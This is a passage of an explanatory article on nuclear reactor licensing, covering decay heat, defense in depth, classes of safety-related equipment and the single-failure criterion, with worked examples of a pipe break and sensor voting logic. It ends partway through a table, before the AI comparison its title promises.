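# Defense in depth and the single-failure criterion in nuclear reactor licensing, and what a similar rule would require of AI

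## How does a reactor license decide that a plant is safe enough?

A nuclear power reactor needs a license from a government regulator before anyone may build or run it. The applicant must submit a safety analysis, which consists of calculations meant to show that the plant would protect the public even in an accident. Two principles shape much of that analysis. Defense in depth means arranging several successive layers of protection so that safety never depends on just one. The single-failure criterion is narrower and requires that a safety system still do its job after any one of its components fails. Both principles address the danger that a reactor keeps producing harmful amounts of heat after shutdown.

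### Heat after shutdown

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons, into the core. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive, and they keep heating the fuel as they decay. Operators can't turn off this heat, which engineers call decay heat.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American power reactors. Its staff compared several ways of calculating decay heat in *Decay Heat Changes to 50.46 and Appendix K*. The middle column below shows their best estimate for a pressurized-water reactor, the most common type. The right-hand column shows the deliberately high curve in Appendix K, the traditional US method for analyzing emergency cooling. Both columns give decay heat as a percentage of the reactor's power before shutdown.

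| Time after shutdown | Best estimate | Appendix K assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5.6% | 7.9% |
| 10 seconds | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| 100 seconds | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) | 1.0% | 1.3% |

After that the decline is slow. A formula in the NRC's *Ultimate Heat Sink* (1981), a guide for staff who review a plant's last-resort source of cooling water, gives about 0.6% of full power after a day and 0.3% after a week, including a 10% allowance for uncertainty. The rule of thumb in Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* is somewhat higher, at 2% within an hour and 1% within a day. For a reactor producing 1,000 megawatts of heat, 0.6% is 6 megawatts, enough to boil away roughly 230 tonnes of water a day. Large power reactors produce about 3,000 megawatts of heat or more. So even a plant that has shut down perfectly needs cooling for a long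 time, and in most existing designs that requires pumps and electricity. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the tsunami cut the electric power, and the failure to remove decay heat that followed caused the accident, as the JAEA's *Calculation of Decay Heat Causing Core Meltdown* (2013) explains.

### Three safety functions

A reactor's protective equipment has three tasks, which engineers call safety functions. It must control the chain reaction, remove heat from the fuel, and confine the radioactive material. The 2016 standard *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* requires all three in every condition of the plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that publishes international safety standards, issued the standard. The equipment must also cool the pools that hold used fuel, since that fuel also gives off decay heat.

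The functions depend on one another, because a loss of cooling can damage the barriers that confine radioactive material. A water-cooled reactor typically has four such barriers: the ceramic fuel itself, the metal tube around it (the cladding), the walls of the cooling circuit, and the containment building. Fuel that loses its cooling can overheat until the cladding fails and the fuel melts, and the resulting steam and gas put pressure on the containment.

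### How the safety analysis argues

Regulators cannot wait for a record of accidents before judging a design, so the applicant has to argue from analysis that the plant is safe enough. Under the IAEA standard, designers must search systematically for every foreseeable event that could have serious consequences or is likely to happen fairly often, and must give a technical reason for leaving any out. They then group similar events and analyze the worst of each group. Typical cases are a break in a reactor coolant pipe, a break in a main steam line, and an unwanted withdrawal of a control rod. A plant's design-basis accidents are those it must withstand under set, pessimistic assumptions.

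Next, the analyst assumes that some of the protection also fails in each accident. Under the "stuck rod" rule in Nuclear Power Training's *Reactor Operation*, a reprinted US Department of Energy handbook, the control rods must be able to shut the reactor down even if one of them fails. The 1981 NRC guide on cooling water goes further. The reviewer assumes that one active component (one that must move to work, such as a pump or valve) fails and that the plant loses electricity from the grid at the same time. The water supply must still cope with the worst combination of weather, including freezing, and must last at least 30 days without refilling unless the applicant can show an acceptable way to refill it. NRC reviewers check the result with their own calculations.

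To offset these assumed failures, the analyst may count only equipment that has credit, meaning permission to assume in the safety analysis that it will work. In the United States, credit goes mainly to a legal class of equipment called safety-related. The design-basis calculation would normally exclude a fire engine in the yard, even though the engine might well save the plant in a real emergency.

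The calculation's inputs are also pessimistic. The decay heat values in the table's Appendix K column are calculated as if the reactor had been running forever, which maximizes the buildup of radioactive fragments. They are then multiplied by 1.2 to cover the largest upward uncertainty in the 1971 draft standard from which the curve comes. The results are a third to nearly a half higher than the best estimate. NRC staff acknowledged that this margin exceeds the real uncertainty about decay heat, and since 1988 US applicants have been allowed to use realistic models instead.

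More pessimistic assumptions do not always make a plant safer. In *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion*, a report for the Canadian regulator, Basic and Vrbanic (2015) draw on IAEA guides to point out that an assumption that is cautious for one system can be incautious for another. For example, assuming a high pressure inside the containment is cautious when sizing the containment walls but optimistic when calculating how quickly emergency water refills the core. Basic and Vrbanic add that excessive caution can lead designers to constrain components in ways that make them less reliable.

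Finally, the analyst compares the result with a limit. Two limits have long been the main ones in the US. Fuel cladding must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) when a coolant pipe breaks, and a person who stands for two hours at the edge of the exclusion area must receive no more than 25 rem (0.25 sievert) of radiation. The NRC's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, the rulebook behind most operating US plants, defines the exclusion area as the land around the reactor where the license holder controls all activities and can remove people. In this part of the license, "safe enough" means that every accident on the list stays under its limit with the assumed failures included, so a pass depends heavily on how good the list is.

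This method is deterministic analysis: the analyst takes specified events and failures as given and does not weigh how likely they are, although designers do consider likelihood when choosing which events to include. In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts search for combinations of equipment failures and human errors that would damage the core, estimate how often each would occur, and add up the results. Regulators can compare the total frequency with a target. For future plants, the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) gives minimum objectives of about one core-damage accident in 100,000 years of operation and one large early release of radioactive material in a million. The probabilistic method can find dangerous combinations that no rule requires analysts to assume, but some of its inputs are hard to quantify. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth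 in Nuclear Safety* (1996) includes among these the reliability of software, the quality of a plant's organization, some human errors, and failures with a common cause. It concludes that deterministic design has to limit their influence. Most regulators now use the two methods together, with the deterministic one as the base.

### Five levels of defense

The 1996 IAEA report, usually known as INSAG-10 after the expert group that wrote it, is also the standard account of defense in depth. Early versions of the idea had three levels: careful design, control of operation, and emergency systems for the accidents that designers had foreseen. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 drew attention to what happens when an accident goes beyond that, and the scheme grew to five levels. Each comes into play when the one before it fails. A single coolant pipe can illustrate all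 of them:

1. The first level prevents abnormal operation and failures. Designers choose a proven steel for the pipe, give it more strength than it should need, and test it thoroughly.
2. The second level detects and controls abnormal operation. If pressure in the pipe drifts upward, an automatic system brings it back before it reaches the point at which the emergency systems would start.
3. The third level controls design-basis accidents. The pipe breaks anyway, and emergency pumps inject water to keep the core covered.
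4. The fourth level controls severe accidents. The emergency pumps fail too and the fuel starts to melt. Operators open a filtered vent, which relieves the pressure in the containment while trapping much of the radioactive material.
5. The fifth level limits the harm from a release. Public authorities tell residents to shelter or leave, and they restrict the sale of local food.

The design-basis calculations described above belong mainly to the third level. The rules are looser at the fourth, where analysts can use best estimates instead of pessimistic ones, and operators can use equipment that would not have counted at earlier levels, such as any available source of fresh water to feed the steam generators. The IAEA experts saw that an applicant might exploit this, and wrote that accident management at the fourth level may not excuse a deficient design at the levels before it. An operator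 also may not run the plant with one level missing on the grounds that four remain.

The scheme has held up fairly well. The IAEA's 2016 standard keeps the five levels, and in 2024 its advisory group judged them valid for small modular reactors too, though specific measures may differ between designs. The boundaries between levels are somewhat disputed. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) gives two numbering systems. Accidents that exceed the design basis but have not melted the core belong to the third level in one and the fourth in the other. The United States has been less committed to a fixed list. According to Nuclear Engineering International, an internal NRC group that studied the lessons of Fukushima concluded that defense in depth is a philosophy that can't easily be given a rigid definition, but also found that American practice has much in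 common with the IAEA's version.

### Layers and spares

People often confuse defense in depth with the single-failure criterion, and similar wording in official documents adds to the confusion. INSAG-10 says the general aim of defense in depth is to ensure that "a single failure" at one level does not spread to later levels. This aim concerns how the levels relate to each other. The single-failure criterion is a test that an analyst applies to one safety system, or to the group of systems that responds to a particular accident. Basic and Vrbanic explain that the system must be able to do its job whichever one failure the analyst picks. The criterion applies mainly within the third level of defense in depth.

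A plant can have defense in depth and still fail the single-failure criterion. Suppose a design has all five levels of defense but relies on one emergency pump at the third. It fails the criterion because losing that pump ends emergency cooling. Adding a second, identical pump with its own valves, power and controls may fix the problem, but it doesn't add a sixth level.

Each complete set of equipment of this kind is called a train, and having more trains than the function needs is called redundancy. Redundancy depends on how much capacity remains after a failure, so counting trains can mislead. If each train can supply all the cooling water the core needs, two are enough for redundancy. If each can supply only half, the plant needs three, because losing one of two would leave the core with too little water.

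Redundancy does little against a flaw that every copy shares. A second key doesn't help if the lock jams. Diversity means performing the same function by different means, as a household does when it fits a keypad to the back door. Independence means that the failure of one train or layer neither causes the failure of another nor shares a cause with it. A spare key left with a neighbor is independent of the one in your pocket, unlike a spare on the same key ring, which would be lost along with it. The IAEA standard requires the five levels to be independent "as far as is practicable", which leaves a good deal to judgment.

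Much of the value of several layers depends on their failing independently. Suppose each of three layers fails once in every hundred times the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). Nobody could test a single layer often enough to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a million, but ordinary operating records can reveal a rate of one in a hundred. INSAG-10 makes a similar case for independent levels, because each then needs only moderate reliability, which past experience can confirm. Now suppose a shared cause, such as a flood, disables all three layers once in every thousand times. The combined failure rate is then at least one in a thousand, about a thousand times worse than before, even though each layer still fails once in a hundred.

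## Which equipment may a safety analysis count on?

A nuclear plant has thousands of pumps, valves, cables and instruments, and many of them could help in an accident. Engineers sort them into classes by how much safety depends on them. In most US plants, the safety analysis counts mainly on equipment in the safety-related class, and rules govern how the owner must buy, test and maintain it.

### The test for safety-related equipment

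The NRC's main rulebook defines safety-related equipment as the equipment relied on to keep working during and after design-basis events, so as to assure at least one of the following:

- the integrity of the reactor coolant pressure boundary, meaning the vessel, pipes, pumps and valves that hold the pressurized cooling water
- the ability to shut the reactor down and keep it safely shut down
- the ability to prevent or limit accidents that could give people offsite a radiation dose comparable to the regulatory guideline, the 25 rem mentioned earlier

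A pump is defined as safety-related because the designer has chosen to rely on it in the analysis, not because it is sturdy or useful. The designer must then give it the treatment required of safety-related equipment.

The definition also depends on a list of design-basis events, and the rulebook's general definitions don't say how to compile it. Applicants have traditionally worked from a chapter of the agency's review manual that suits large water-cooled reactors, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a package of rule changes proposed in July 2026. The chapter is less useful for designing reactors cooled by gas or molten salt. The package would add a definition of design-basis events. That definition matters because when an event drops off the list, equipment needed only for that event no longer has to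 be safety-related.

US rules also use a broader term, "important to safety", which covers everything that helps give reasonable assurance that the plant can run without undue risk to the public. Safety-related equipment is only part of this category. For example, the NRC's rule on electrical equipment also covers equipment that is not safety-related but whose failure could stop safety-related equipment from working, and some of the instruments that operators need after an accident. Parts of the industry used to treat the two terms as synonyms, but NRC staff rejected that reading in a 1984 letter to license holders. Equipment that is important to safety but not safety-related must still suit its role, but the design-basis analysis generally does not rely on it.

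### What the label brings

The broadest duty is quality assurance. In 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), added requirements called Appendix B to its regulations. According to the NRC, plants were becoming more complex, and incidents and near-misses had shown a need for formal programs to prevent errors in design, manufacture and construction. Appendix B's 18 criteria cover matters such as design checks, purchasing, inspection, record-keeping and audits. An owner who installs a safety-related valve should be able to produce paperwork showing who made it, to what specification, and who checked it. The owner can also buy an ordinary commercial part and "dedicate" it, which means identifying the characteristics the part needs for its safety task and verifying each one.

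The owner must also show that the equipment will work in the conditions of the accident, a step known as qualification. For electrical equipment that may have to run in steam or radiation, the usual evidence is a test on a sample. A laboratory ages the sample to its expected condition at the end of its service life, then exposes it to the heat, pressure and moisture of the accident. Qualification for earthquakes is separate and relies on shaking tables, calculation or both.

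Plant staff then must keep testing the equipment for as long as the plant runs. The operating license also limits how long the reactor may stay at power while important safety-related equipment is out of service. For one of two emergency cooling trains, the limit is commonly 72 hours.

### One pump through the test

An emergency injection pump in a pressurized-water reactor sits outside the containment and stands idle until a coolant pipe breaks, when it pumps water into the core. The pump is not part of the pressure boundary, because on a pipe that passes through the containment wall the boundary ends at the outermost isolation valve. Even if the plant can also shut down without the pump, it is still safety-related, because without its water the fuel would overheat and the release could raise offsite doses above the guideline.

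Any equipment the pump needs to do its job must also be safety-related. The pump's motor needs electricity when the grid is down, so the emergency diesel generator and the cables between them must qualify. If the motor would overheat without the cooler in its room, the cooler and its water supply must qualify too. The owner buys all of this under Appendix B, shows that it can survive the design earthquake, and qualifies the electrical parts for any heat and radiation that could reach the room. Every few months the staff run the pump and compare its flow and vibration with earlier results. If the pump fails, they have three days to repair it before they must start shutting down the plant, even if the plant is otherwise running normally.

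The same plant has main feedwater pumps, which send water to the steam generators whenever the reactor is making power. They run for months at a time and have a much longer record of successful operation than the emergency pump. One of them might well help remove heat after a pipe break, but the analyst still leaves them out of the safety analysis.

### Why equipment that would probably work gets no credit

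The feedwater pump's record comes from normal operation, so it is little evidence of how the pump would perform in an accident or an earthquake. The pump depends on the plant's normal supplies of power and steam, which an accident may cut off, and the owner may never have shown that the building around it can withstand an earthquake.

Giving credit to equipment based on its proven reliability, whatever its class, is difficult because reliability is hard to prove. *Policy and Technical Issues Associated with the Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems* (Taylor, 1994), a paper the NRC's top staff official sent to the agency's commissioners, records that the staff agreed with an expert advisory committee that it was infeasible to demonstrate the reliability of individual equipment at a particular plant. An emergency pump, for example, may start only a few dozen times in a decade, nearly always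 in a test. Regulators therefore check how people designed, built, tested and maintained the equipment instead.

The exclusion is strict when analysts calculate radiation doses after an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes that these calculations credit only safety-related features with limiting the consequences. The exclusion is also one-sided, because the analyst normally has to assume that an ordinary control system operates if that would make the accident worse. In a few cases, analysts may count on ordinary equipment to help. When a steam line breaks, for instance, NRC staff have accepted ordinary turbine valves as a backup when the analyst assumes that a safety-related isolation valve has failed.

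Whether an applicant may count on a piece of equipment also depends on the analysis. A station blackout, in which a plant loses both the grid and its own emergency AC generators, is outside the traditional design basis, and a separate rule covers it. For that event, a plant may count on an alternate power source that isn't safety-related. The NRC requires that source to have enough capacity, be available in time, and have minimal potential to fail from the same cause as the supplies it replaces. An applicant could therefore count on a generator in the blackout analysis but not in the pipe-break analysis.

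### Backup systems in passive plants

Equipment is classed as safety-related because the safety analysis relies on it, so a designer can shrink that class by relying on less equipment. This became a practical problem for the NRC in the early 1990s, when Westinghouse and General Electric proposed reactors with passive safety systems. In these designs, gravity, density differences and stored energy move the emergency cooling water. The systems have no pumps, and their valves work on batteries, air pressure or the pressure of the water itself.

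The designers kept pumps and diesel generators as a first line of defense, but classed nearly all of them as non-safety and took no credit for them in the design-basis analysis. Taylor pointed out that the NRC had treated many such systems in existing plants as safety-related. Equipment that had been closely regulated for decades was therefore about to fall outside the main rules, although it would do much the same work.

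NRC staff were reluctant to let that happen because they weren't certain how well the passive systems would perform. *Consolidation of SECY-94-084 and SECY-95-132* (Crutchfield, 1995), a memorandum that collects the positions the commissioners approved, gives the example of a check valve, which opens when water pushes on it from one side. In an older plant, a pump can force a stuck check valve open, but the gentle pressure of a gravity-fed system might not. Tests could reduce the uncertainty, but what remained made the ordinary pumps more important as a backup.

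The answer was a middle category, known as regulatory treatment of non-safety systems. It covers a non-safety system if the plant relies on it for any of these purposes:

- meeting NRC rules for events beyond the design basis, such as station blackout
- keeping the plant safe after the first 72 hours, or dealing with earthquakes
- keeping the estimated frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 years of reactor operation, and of a large release below one in a million
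- keeping the containment effective in a severe accident
- preventing harmful interactions between systems

The 72-hour cutoff comes from a requirement that utilities set for these designs. The passive systems must work for that long without operators or outside help. After that, ordinary pumps may have to refill the tanks or take over the cooling, because the fuel in a large reactor still gives off several megawatts of decay heat.

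To check the frequency targets, the designer reruns the probabilistic risk assessment without the non-safety backups. If the passive systems meet the targets alone, the backups need no special oversight for this purpose. If they don't, the designer adds active systems back to the model until it meets the targets, and those systems come under oversight. The designer also considers for oversight any systems that help prevent accidents from starting, because the model keeps the original frequency of such events.

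Each system selected in this way gets a "mission", a statement of how well and how reliably it must perform. The designer then sets requirements in proportion to the system's importance. These may include simple limits on time out of service, but Crutchfield says explicitly that the staff would not impose all the safety-related criteria. The system still gets no credit in the design-basis analysis. The arrangement seems a reasonable compromise, but it depends heavily on the risk assessment, and some of the uncertainty that worried the staff is hard to include in such an assessment.

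### Sorting by risk

Conversely, some safety-related equipment turns out to matter very little. A small drain valve may carry the label because of the system it belongs to, even though its failure would hardly change the chance of core damage. In 2004 the NRC adopted a voluntary rule, section 50.69 of its regulations, that lets plants sort equipment into four categories based on its legal label and its importance to risk. A panel of plant experts judges the importance to risk, using the risk assessment together with considerations such as defense in depth.

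| | High safety significance | Low safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | Box 1: keeps all the usual requirements | Box 3: the owner may drop many of them, including Appendix B |
| Not safety-related | Box 2: the owner must make sure that treatment matches the reliability assumed in the risk assessment | Box 4: ordinary commercial treatment |

Most of the savings come from Box 3. The design-basis analysis can still take credit for its equipment, and the owner must still have reasonable confidence that the equipment would work in an accident or an earthquake. But the owner no longer has to support that confidence with most of the usual treatment, including the full Appendix B program and formal environmental qualification, and can buy many replacement parts on the ordinary market.

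Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, is an optional licensing route that took effect in April 2026. It has included a middle class of equipment from the start. Equipment is safety-related if the applicant relies on it to keep doses from design-basis accidents under 25 rem and it warrants special treatment. The definition does not refer to a coolant pressure boundary, which makes it easier to apply to reactors with unpressurized coolant. The middle class, called "non-safety-related but safety-significant", holds equipment that the plant relies on for adequate defense in depth or for functions that matter to risk. All other equipment is "non-safety-significant".

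Appendix B is mandatory only for the safety-related class. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety categorization and special treatments* allows applicants to apply selected parts of it to the middle class where performance, reliability or uncertainty calls for them. As a result, developers can use commercial-grade construction for much of the plant, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). This includes middle-class equipment whose special treatment doesn't cover design or installation.

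### Graded classes outside the United States

Many other countries have always relied less on a single yes-or-no label. The IAEA's guide SSG-30, published in 2014, classifies functions first and then equipment. The designer puts each function into one of three categories according to how severe the consequences would be if it failed, how likely the plant is to need it, and how soon. Bringing a design-basis accident under control belongs in the top category if failure would have severe consequences. Keeping the plant safe in the longer term afterwards, or backing up a top-category function, typically belongs in the second. Equipment takes its class from the function it performs, and higher classes must meet stricter engineering rules.

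The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61226 has a parallel scheme for control and power systems. Category A functions play a principal role in safety, category B functions a complementary role, and category C functions an auxiliary or indirect role.

These grades don't correspond exactly to the American label. A pump that backs up the main emergency cooling might be in the second IAEA class, with specific engineering requirements, while at a traditional US plant it might be classed as non-safety and regulated through a special rule. The IAEA also uses "safety related item" for an item that is important to safety but does not belong to a safety system, which is nearly the opposite of the American meaning.

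### Is the label worth what it costs?

Critics have long argued that the safety-related label adds much to the price of equipment without making it correspondingly more reliable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports complaints that Appendix B is prescriptive, has not changed in substance since 1970, and doesn't explicitly address software or 3D printing. It also reports complaints that many suppliers outside the nuclear industry don't know Appendix B, which makes parts and services harder to buy. A manufacturer that sells thousands of pumps to refineries also hears about defects quickly, so its standard product may be at least as dependable as a nuclear version it builds a few times a decade.

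The NRC has accepted part of this. It created the four boxes, and its 2026 proposal would offer an alternative to Appendix B, called Appendix T, that is closer to international quality standards. Only plants that copy one already built and operated could use the alternative, and safety-related equipment would still need formal quality assurance. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency's chairman expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

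Failure records could settle only part of the dispute. If commercial and safety-related pumps broke down equally often in routine service, that would be good evidence that much of the extra manufacturing paperwork is wasted. But it would be little evidence of how either type would perform in hot steam or after a large earthquake, since hardly any pumps have faced those conditions outside a laboratory. The case for qualification is therefore stronger than the case for the full Appendix B program, at least for equipment that would have to work in a harsh environment.

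## What does the single-failure criterion require?

The analyst must assume that part of the equipment in a safety analysis fails, even when all of it has qualified for credit. In the United States, this requirement comes from the 55 General Design Criteria for water-cooled power reactors, in Appendix A of the NRC's main rulebook.

### The definition, clause by clause

The NRC defines a single failure as any occurrence that leaves a component unable to do its safety task. The extent of the damage doesn't matter. A valve that jams shut has failed if its task is to open, even if a mechanic could free it in five minutes. The IAEA standard that Basic and Vrbanic quote also requires analysts to treat spurious action, such as a valve opening when it should stay closed, as a type of failure.

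The definition then treats several failures that result from one occurrence as one failure. In NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 505th Meeting* (2003), an NRC engineer gives the example of a power spike that reaches equipment without fuses. Everything the spike burns out counts as part of the same single failure. Similarly, if one circuit breaker feeds six pumps, an analyst who assumes the breaker fails must also assume that all six pumps are lost. This gives designers a strong reason to keep trains separate, because two trains that depend on one breaker count as lost together. But an unrelated valve that sticks an hour later is a second failure, which the analyst does not have to assume.

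It is less clear whether an underlying cause, such as a design error repeated in every train, is also an "occurrence". People at the 2003 meeting disagreed, and regulators handle shared causes largely through separate rules.

The last part of the definition requires the system to survive the failure of any active component while all passive components work, and the failure of a passive component while all active ones work. It need not survive a stuck valve and a leaking pipe at the same time. In electrical systems, analysts must always consider passive failures, such as a broken cable. For pipes, tanks and other fluid equipment, a footnote in the Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, the notice that adopted Appendix A, described the conditions for assuming passive failures as "under development". Those conditions are still unfinished in the 2026 text,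 and in practice analysts leave many of these failures out.

### Where the criterion applies

Seven of the General Design Criteria use the words "single failure":

| Criterion | System | Task that must survive the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Onsite electric power, including batteries | Supplying the safety equipment |
| 21 | Protection system (sensors and logic) | Shutting down the reactor and starting emergency equipment |
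| 34 | Residual heat removal | Carrying decay heat away from the core |
| 35 | Emergency core cooling | Cooling the core after a loss of coolant |
| 38 | Containment heat removal | Lowering pressure and temperature in the containment |
| 41 | Containment atmosphere cleanup | Controlling radioactive material and hydrogen in the containment |
| 44 | Cooling water | Carrying heat from safety equipment to a river, the sea or the air |

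The NRC's *Some Observations on Risk-Informing Appendices A & B*, a 2002 report for the agency's advisory committee, counts nine criteria. The other two are presumably criterion 24, which requires the plant to tolerate the failure of one part shared by its protection and control systems, and criterion 25, which requires it to tolerate one malfunction of the control rods.

The five criteria for cooling and containment systems (34, 35, 38, 41 and 44) also address loss of electric power. Each system must work on the plant's own power when the grid is lost, and on grid power when the plant's own supply is lost. In both cases the analyst must also assume a single failure, so losing the grid does not count as that failure. Criterion 33, which covers the equipment that replaces water lost through small leaks, sets the same two power conditions but does not mention a single failure.

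Criterion 17 is less strict about the grid connection than about the onsite supply. It requires two physically independent circuits from the grid, but both may pass through one switchyard, where a single fire or fault could cut them off. That seems tolerable mainly because the analyst has to show that the plant can cope without the grid anyway.

### From draft criteria to binding rule

Regulators used the idea before they wrote it down. In November 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission released 27 draft criteria, which mostly recorded principles its staff already applied when reviewing reactors. Twenty-two parties commented on the draft, including reactor manufacturers, national laboratories and the governor of New Jersey.

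The next version, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Proposed Amendment to 10 CFR 50* (1967), had 70 criteria. One single-sentence criterion established that multiple failures from one event count as one failure. For emergency cooling and emergency power, the draft required plants to withstand only the failure of an active component. But it was stricter than the later rule in calling for at least two emergency core cooling systems, preferably of different design, each able to cool the core alone, with no active components in common.

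The final rule of February 1971 extended the test to passive components, at least on paper, and turned what would have been guidance into minimum requirements for water-cooled plants. But it no longer required two emergency core cooling systems. One was enough if it had "suitable redundancy" to survive a single failure. Two identical trains could satisfy that wording, whereas the 1967 draft had leaned toward two different systems. The Atomic Energy Commission acknowledged that it had not yet settled how much redundancy and diversity fluid systems need, or how to treat systematic failures that affect several redundant parts at once. Appendix A still lists both questions as unresolved 55 years later.

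The criteria contain no numerical reliability targets. As the NRC's 2002 report explains, they call for redundancy and diversity instead, on the presumption that these make systems more reliable. That was sensible at the time, because the first large probabilistic study of US reactors did not appear until 1975.

In the same years, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers wrote its own version of the criterion, IEEE 279, which it proposed in 1968 and revised in 1971. The standard requires that no single failure within the protection system prevent that system from acting when needed. The NRC later wrote the standard into its regulations. NRC's *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), a draft guide, lists both versions alongside their successor, IEEE 603, which covers the power and controls of safety systems in general. The version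 that applies to a plant depends partly on when the plant got its license.

A companion standard, IEEE 379, explains how to carry out the analysis. In June 1973 regulators accepted its 1972 trial edition, with conditions, in Regulatory Guide 1.53. Such guides are not binding, but an applicant who follows one can expect the staff to accept the method. The guide stayed unchanged for 30 years while IEEE published four new editions of the standard. According to NRC's *Draft Final Revision 1 to Regulatory Guide 1.53* (2003), plant owners used various editions during that time when they modified their plants. In 2003, NRC endorsed the 2000 edition.

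The current edition, IEEE's *Application of the Single-Failure Criterion to Nuclear Power Generating Station Safety Systems* (2014), covers only electrical power, instruments and controls. Other rules determine which systems must meet the criterion. A separate standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Single failure criteria for light water reactor safety-related fluid systems* (1981), covered pumps and pipes but is now inactive.

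### The analysis in six steps

NRC staff took the advisory committee through the IEEE method at the 2003 meeting. Combined with the conditions that Basic and Vrbanic set out, it amounts to roughly this:

1. Name the safety function, such as cooling the core, and the actions that achieve it, such as starting the injection pumps.
2. Draw the boundary. List each set of equipment that could perform the function by itself, including its power, controls and cooling. Check that at least two sets share nothing, down to relays, switchgear and even location. Where they do share something, look for faults that could spread through it, such as a short circuit or low voltage.
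3. Choose the design-basis event and assume all the damage it causes. If steam from a broken pipe would disable a motor nearby, that motor is lost before the analyst has assumed any single failure.
4. Assume that every known type of failure that routine tests and alarms cannot reveal has already happened.
5. Fail each component in turn, along with everything that its failure brings down. The failure may come before the event or at any point during it.
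6. Find the failure that leaves the plant worst off, and compare the result with the limit.

A design that looks redundant can fail at the fourth step. Suppose two relay contacts are wired side by side so that either one can start a pump, and the monthly test checks only whether the pump starts. One contact could be dead for years without anyone noticing. The analyst must therefore assume it is dead, and then the failure of the other contact keeps the pump from starting. The better remedy is usually to change the test to check each contact separately.

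The first step leaves room for judgment. Some older boiling-water reactors have only one system that can inject water at high pressure. If it fails, the plant releases steam to lower the pressure, and other pumps then inject water. One committee member pointed out that such a plant fails the test if the function is "inject water at high pressure" but passes if the function is "cool the core". Another complained that "system" could mean whatever the analyst wanted. NRC staff conceded that the result depends on how the analyst defines the function, but thought it reasonable to judge the loss of a whole system against the broader aim of cooling the core. That aim seems right, since what matters to the public is whether the fuel stays cool. However, an applicant can hide a weak system by defining functions broadly enough.

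Sites with several reactors need an extra check because reactors may share equipment such as a diesel generator. Under the 2000 edition of IEEE 379, each reactor must cope with a single failure in its unshared systems, even if another reactor has one at the same time. A failure at one reactor also must not stop the shared equipment from serving the other.

### A large pipe break with one diesel generator lost

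One example is a pressurized-water reactor with two emergency trains, A and B. Each has a diesel generator, a battery, injection pumps, containment sprays and a supply of cooling water, and each can cool the core by itself. The plant also has accumulators, tanks of water under gas pressure that empty into the reactor without pumps when the reactor's pressure falls.

The function is to cool the core, and the event is a complete break of the largest coolant pipe. Water and steam rush into the containment, and reactor pressure collapses within seconds. The analyst also assumes the plant loses grid power. Sensors detect the falling pressure and signal both diesel generators to start.

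Now the analyst assumes that generator A does not start. Every motor that depends on it stays idle, including those that drive train A's injection pumps, spray pump and cooling-water pump. Under the definition, all of this is one failure. Generator B comes up to speed, typically in about ten seconds, and its pumps start in sequence to avoid overloading it. Meanwhile, the accumulators discharge, although the one connected to the broken pipe spills its water into the containment. Train B then has to refill the reactor and keep the core covered, even though some of its water also runs out through the break.

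Cooling the core is hardest in the first few minutes, when much of it is uncovered and the cladding heats up. Later, the cooling system usually has spare capacity. In a reactor that produced 3,000 megawatts of heat before shutdown, the pessimistic decay heat curve gives 75 megawatts after 17 minutes, enough to boil about 33 kilograms of water a second. One low-pressure pump in a large plant can deliver several times that much water. If the calculated cladding temperature stays below 2,200°F and the other limits are also met, the plant passes the analysis for this failure.

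The analyst still has to try the others:

| Assumed failure | Equipment lost | Equipment left |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A does not start | All powered equipment in train A | All of train B |
| Battery A fails | Usually the same, because the generator needs battery power to start | All of train B |
| Low-pressure pump A fails | That pump | All of train B and the rest of train A |
| Injection valve B stays shut | Flow from the train B pumps behind it | All of train A and the sprays of train B |

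The worst single failure can differ from one limit to another, so the analyst may need more than one calculation. Losing a generator disables the most equipment, including half of the containment sprays, so it is probably the worst failure for containment pressure. For the fuel, losing one low-pressure pump can be worse, because both sets of sprays then keep running and lower the containment pressure, which slows the refilling of the core.

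The size of the break also matters. The NRC's rule on emergency cooling, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, requires calculations for breaks of different sizes. A small break may leave the reactor at high pressure for hours. The low-pressure pumps cannot inject at that pressure, so a high-pressure pump becomes the important one.

In this example, the pipe has broken, the grid has gone down and a generator has failed, but only the generator counts as the single failure. If a valve in train B also stuck, the pumps might deliver no water and the fuel could melt, but the plant would still have met the criterion.

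### Four sensors and two votes

The protection system has to guard against two opposite errors. A sensor channel can fail silently, showing normal pressure while the real pressure is falling, or it can trip when there is no emergency. A false shutdown is expensive and disturbs the plant unnecessarily, and starting emergency equipment by mistake can also cause problems.

A common solution is to use four channels and act when any two of them trip. If the pressure is falling and one channel fails to trip, the other three can still detect the drop, and only two are needed. A single false trip at normal pressure does nothing, because a second channel would also have to trip.

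Simpler arrangements handle one of these errors but not the other, or have no margin left while technicians test a channel:

| Votes needed | One channel silent | One channel trips falsely | One channel silent while another is out for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | Acts | Acts needlessly | Does not act |
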